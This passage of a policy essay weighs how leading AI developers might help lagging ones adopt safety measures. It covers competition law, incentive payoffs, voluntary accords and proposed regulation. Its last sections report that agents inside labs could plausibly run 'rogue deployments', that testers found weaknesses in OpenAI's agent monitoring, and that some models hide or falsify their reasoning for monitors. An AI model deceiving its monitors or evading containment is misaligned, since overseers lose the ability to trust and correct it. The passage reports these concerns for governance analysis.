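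If all this fails, the lag between closed and open models still gives defenders time. Open models may match today's best closed ones in four to seven months, so hospitals and banks can use the closed models to find and repair their own weaknesses first. This is another form of Brooks's inner wall, and it doesn't require the laggard's co-operation.

### Competition law

Companies that agree with one another to hold back products risk breaking competition law, even if their motive is safety. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

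Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow waiver of competition law for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to competition experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

The experts' preference makes sense for most of the help described here. A company that publishes a classifier, a test or an incident report runs little antitrust risk, because it acts alone and leaves its competitors free to do as they like. Joint research into safety methods is somewhat riskier, especially if the companies also discuss products or prices. An agreement to delay releases until everyone meets a standard is much riskier, because customers wait longer and have less choice. So is an agreement to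 refuse business to a careless competitor.

Competition law therefore lets leading AI developers give safety tools to a developer that lags behind, but it doesn't let them jointly punish that developer for not using the tools. If the lagging developer is unwilling, the leaders need a government to punish it. A government can also set the safety standard and the deadline for meeting it, so that the companies don't have to agree on them.

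### Gifts compared with binding rules

A payoff table shows why a gift may not be enough for a rich company. In this invented example, two developers each decide whether to adopt a safety measure that costs 2 and brings the adopter a private benefit of 3. If only one adopts it, customers who dislike delays and refusals move to the other, so the adopter loses 4 and the other gains 4. The columns show one developer's payoff.

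| Policy | Adopts, and so does the other | Skips while the other adopts | Adopts while the other skips | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Gift of 2 for adopting | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Fine of 4 for skipping | 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Gift of 2 and fine of 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

Without a policy, each developer does better by skipping the measure, whatever the other does. A gift that covers the measure's whole cost doesn't change this, because the developer still fears losing customers. The gift would have to exceed 3. A fine of more than 3 also works, and so does a gift of 2 combined with a fine of more than 1. Help therefore reduces the penalty needed, as it does for weak states.

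The United States has begun with voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI), according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

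The accord could help at xAI, which SpaceX owns and which the index criticized for having no safety team. It meets some of the earlier conditions for aid, since it has dates and outside inspection, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no fixed penalty. The accord does not cover Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four of the index's nine developers that have not published a full safety framework.

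Amodei wants binding laws for frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

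Sacks has a point, because Anthropic already does much of what the plan would require, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost its competitors. But any standard that the most careful company already meets gives it this advantage, and refusing all such standards would let the least careful company set the level. Legislators could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by having an independent body write the tests and by exempting developers whose models fall well below the frontier.

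Foreign competitors are a harder problem for the plan. If a 60- to 90-day wait stopped all progress at American companies while Chinese ones carried on, a lead of four to seven months would shrink to one to five months. The actual loss would be smaller, since the wait limits only one use of a new model. Repeated waits would still add up, unless the same rules applied in China or the American companies used the time to make later work faster.

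The prospect of regulation already seems to influence some companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though the reviewers found that these often lacked measurable limits, independent audits or clear authority to stop a release. An approaching deadline evidently isn't enough for every company, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has the most detailed AI law.

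The Venice scientists suggested making access to markets depend on meeting global standards. Like the limits on flights by badly supervised airlines, this would reach foreign companies that a national law cannot. It would work best on companies that sell hosted services to foreign customers. Companies that give their weights away would lose less if denied access, though they may still want foreign businesses to pay for support or advertise their success.

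### Whether the leaders are safe enough to teach

The case for helping developers that fall short assumes that the leading developers' own safety methods work. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, has twice found reasons to doubt this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission.

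In October 2026 METR reported on a trial in which it tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed them, but METR has not checked the fixes. A competitor that had copied the system before the trial would also have copied its weaknesses, and might have taken more risks because it trusted the system.

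The companies' newest models may be even harder to control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

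The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't say how many employees agree with them, but the companies' replies barely contradict them. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. If the employees are right, the companies with the best safety grades have the world's most dangerous models. A donor who could provide one more team of safety engineers might then do more good by sending it to Anthropic or OpenAI than to Z.ai. Effort at the capability leader also prevented more risk in the earlier example.

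The leaders can still teach some things well. A laggard whose model matches one that OpenAI or Anthropic released six months ago needs the protections that worked on that older model, and the leaders have had six months to learn which ones worked. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning may be useful for GLM-5.2 even if it fails on the newest systems. The leader should share a method's known failures along with the method, and say at what level of capability those failures began.

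OpenAI learned of weaknesses its own staff had missed because it gave outsiders at METR enough access to look for them. Z.ai or xAI could also do this with testers of its own choosing, without having to trust OpenAI's judgement about anything else.
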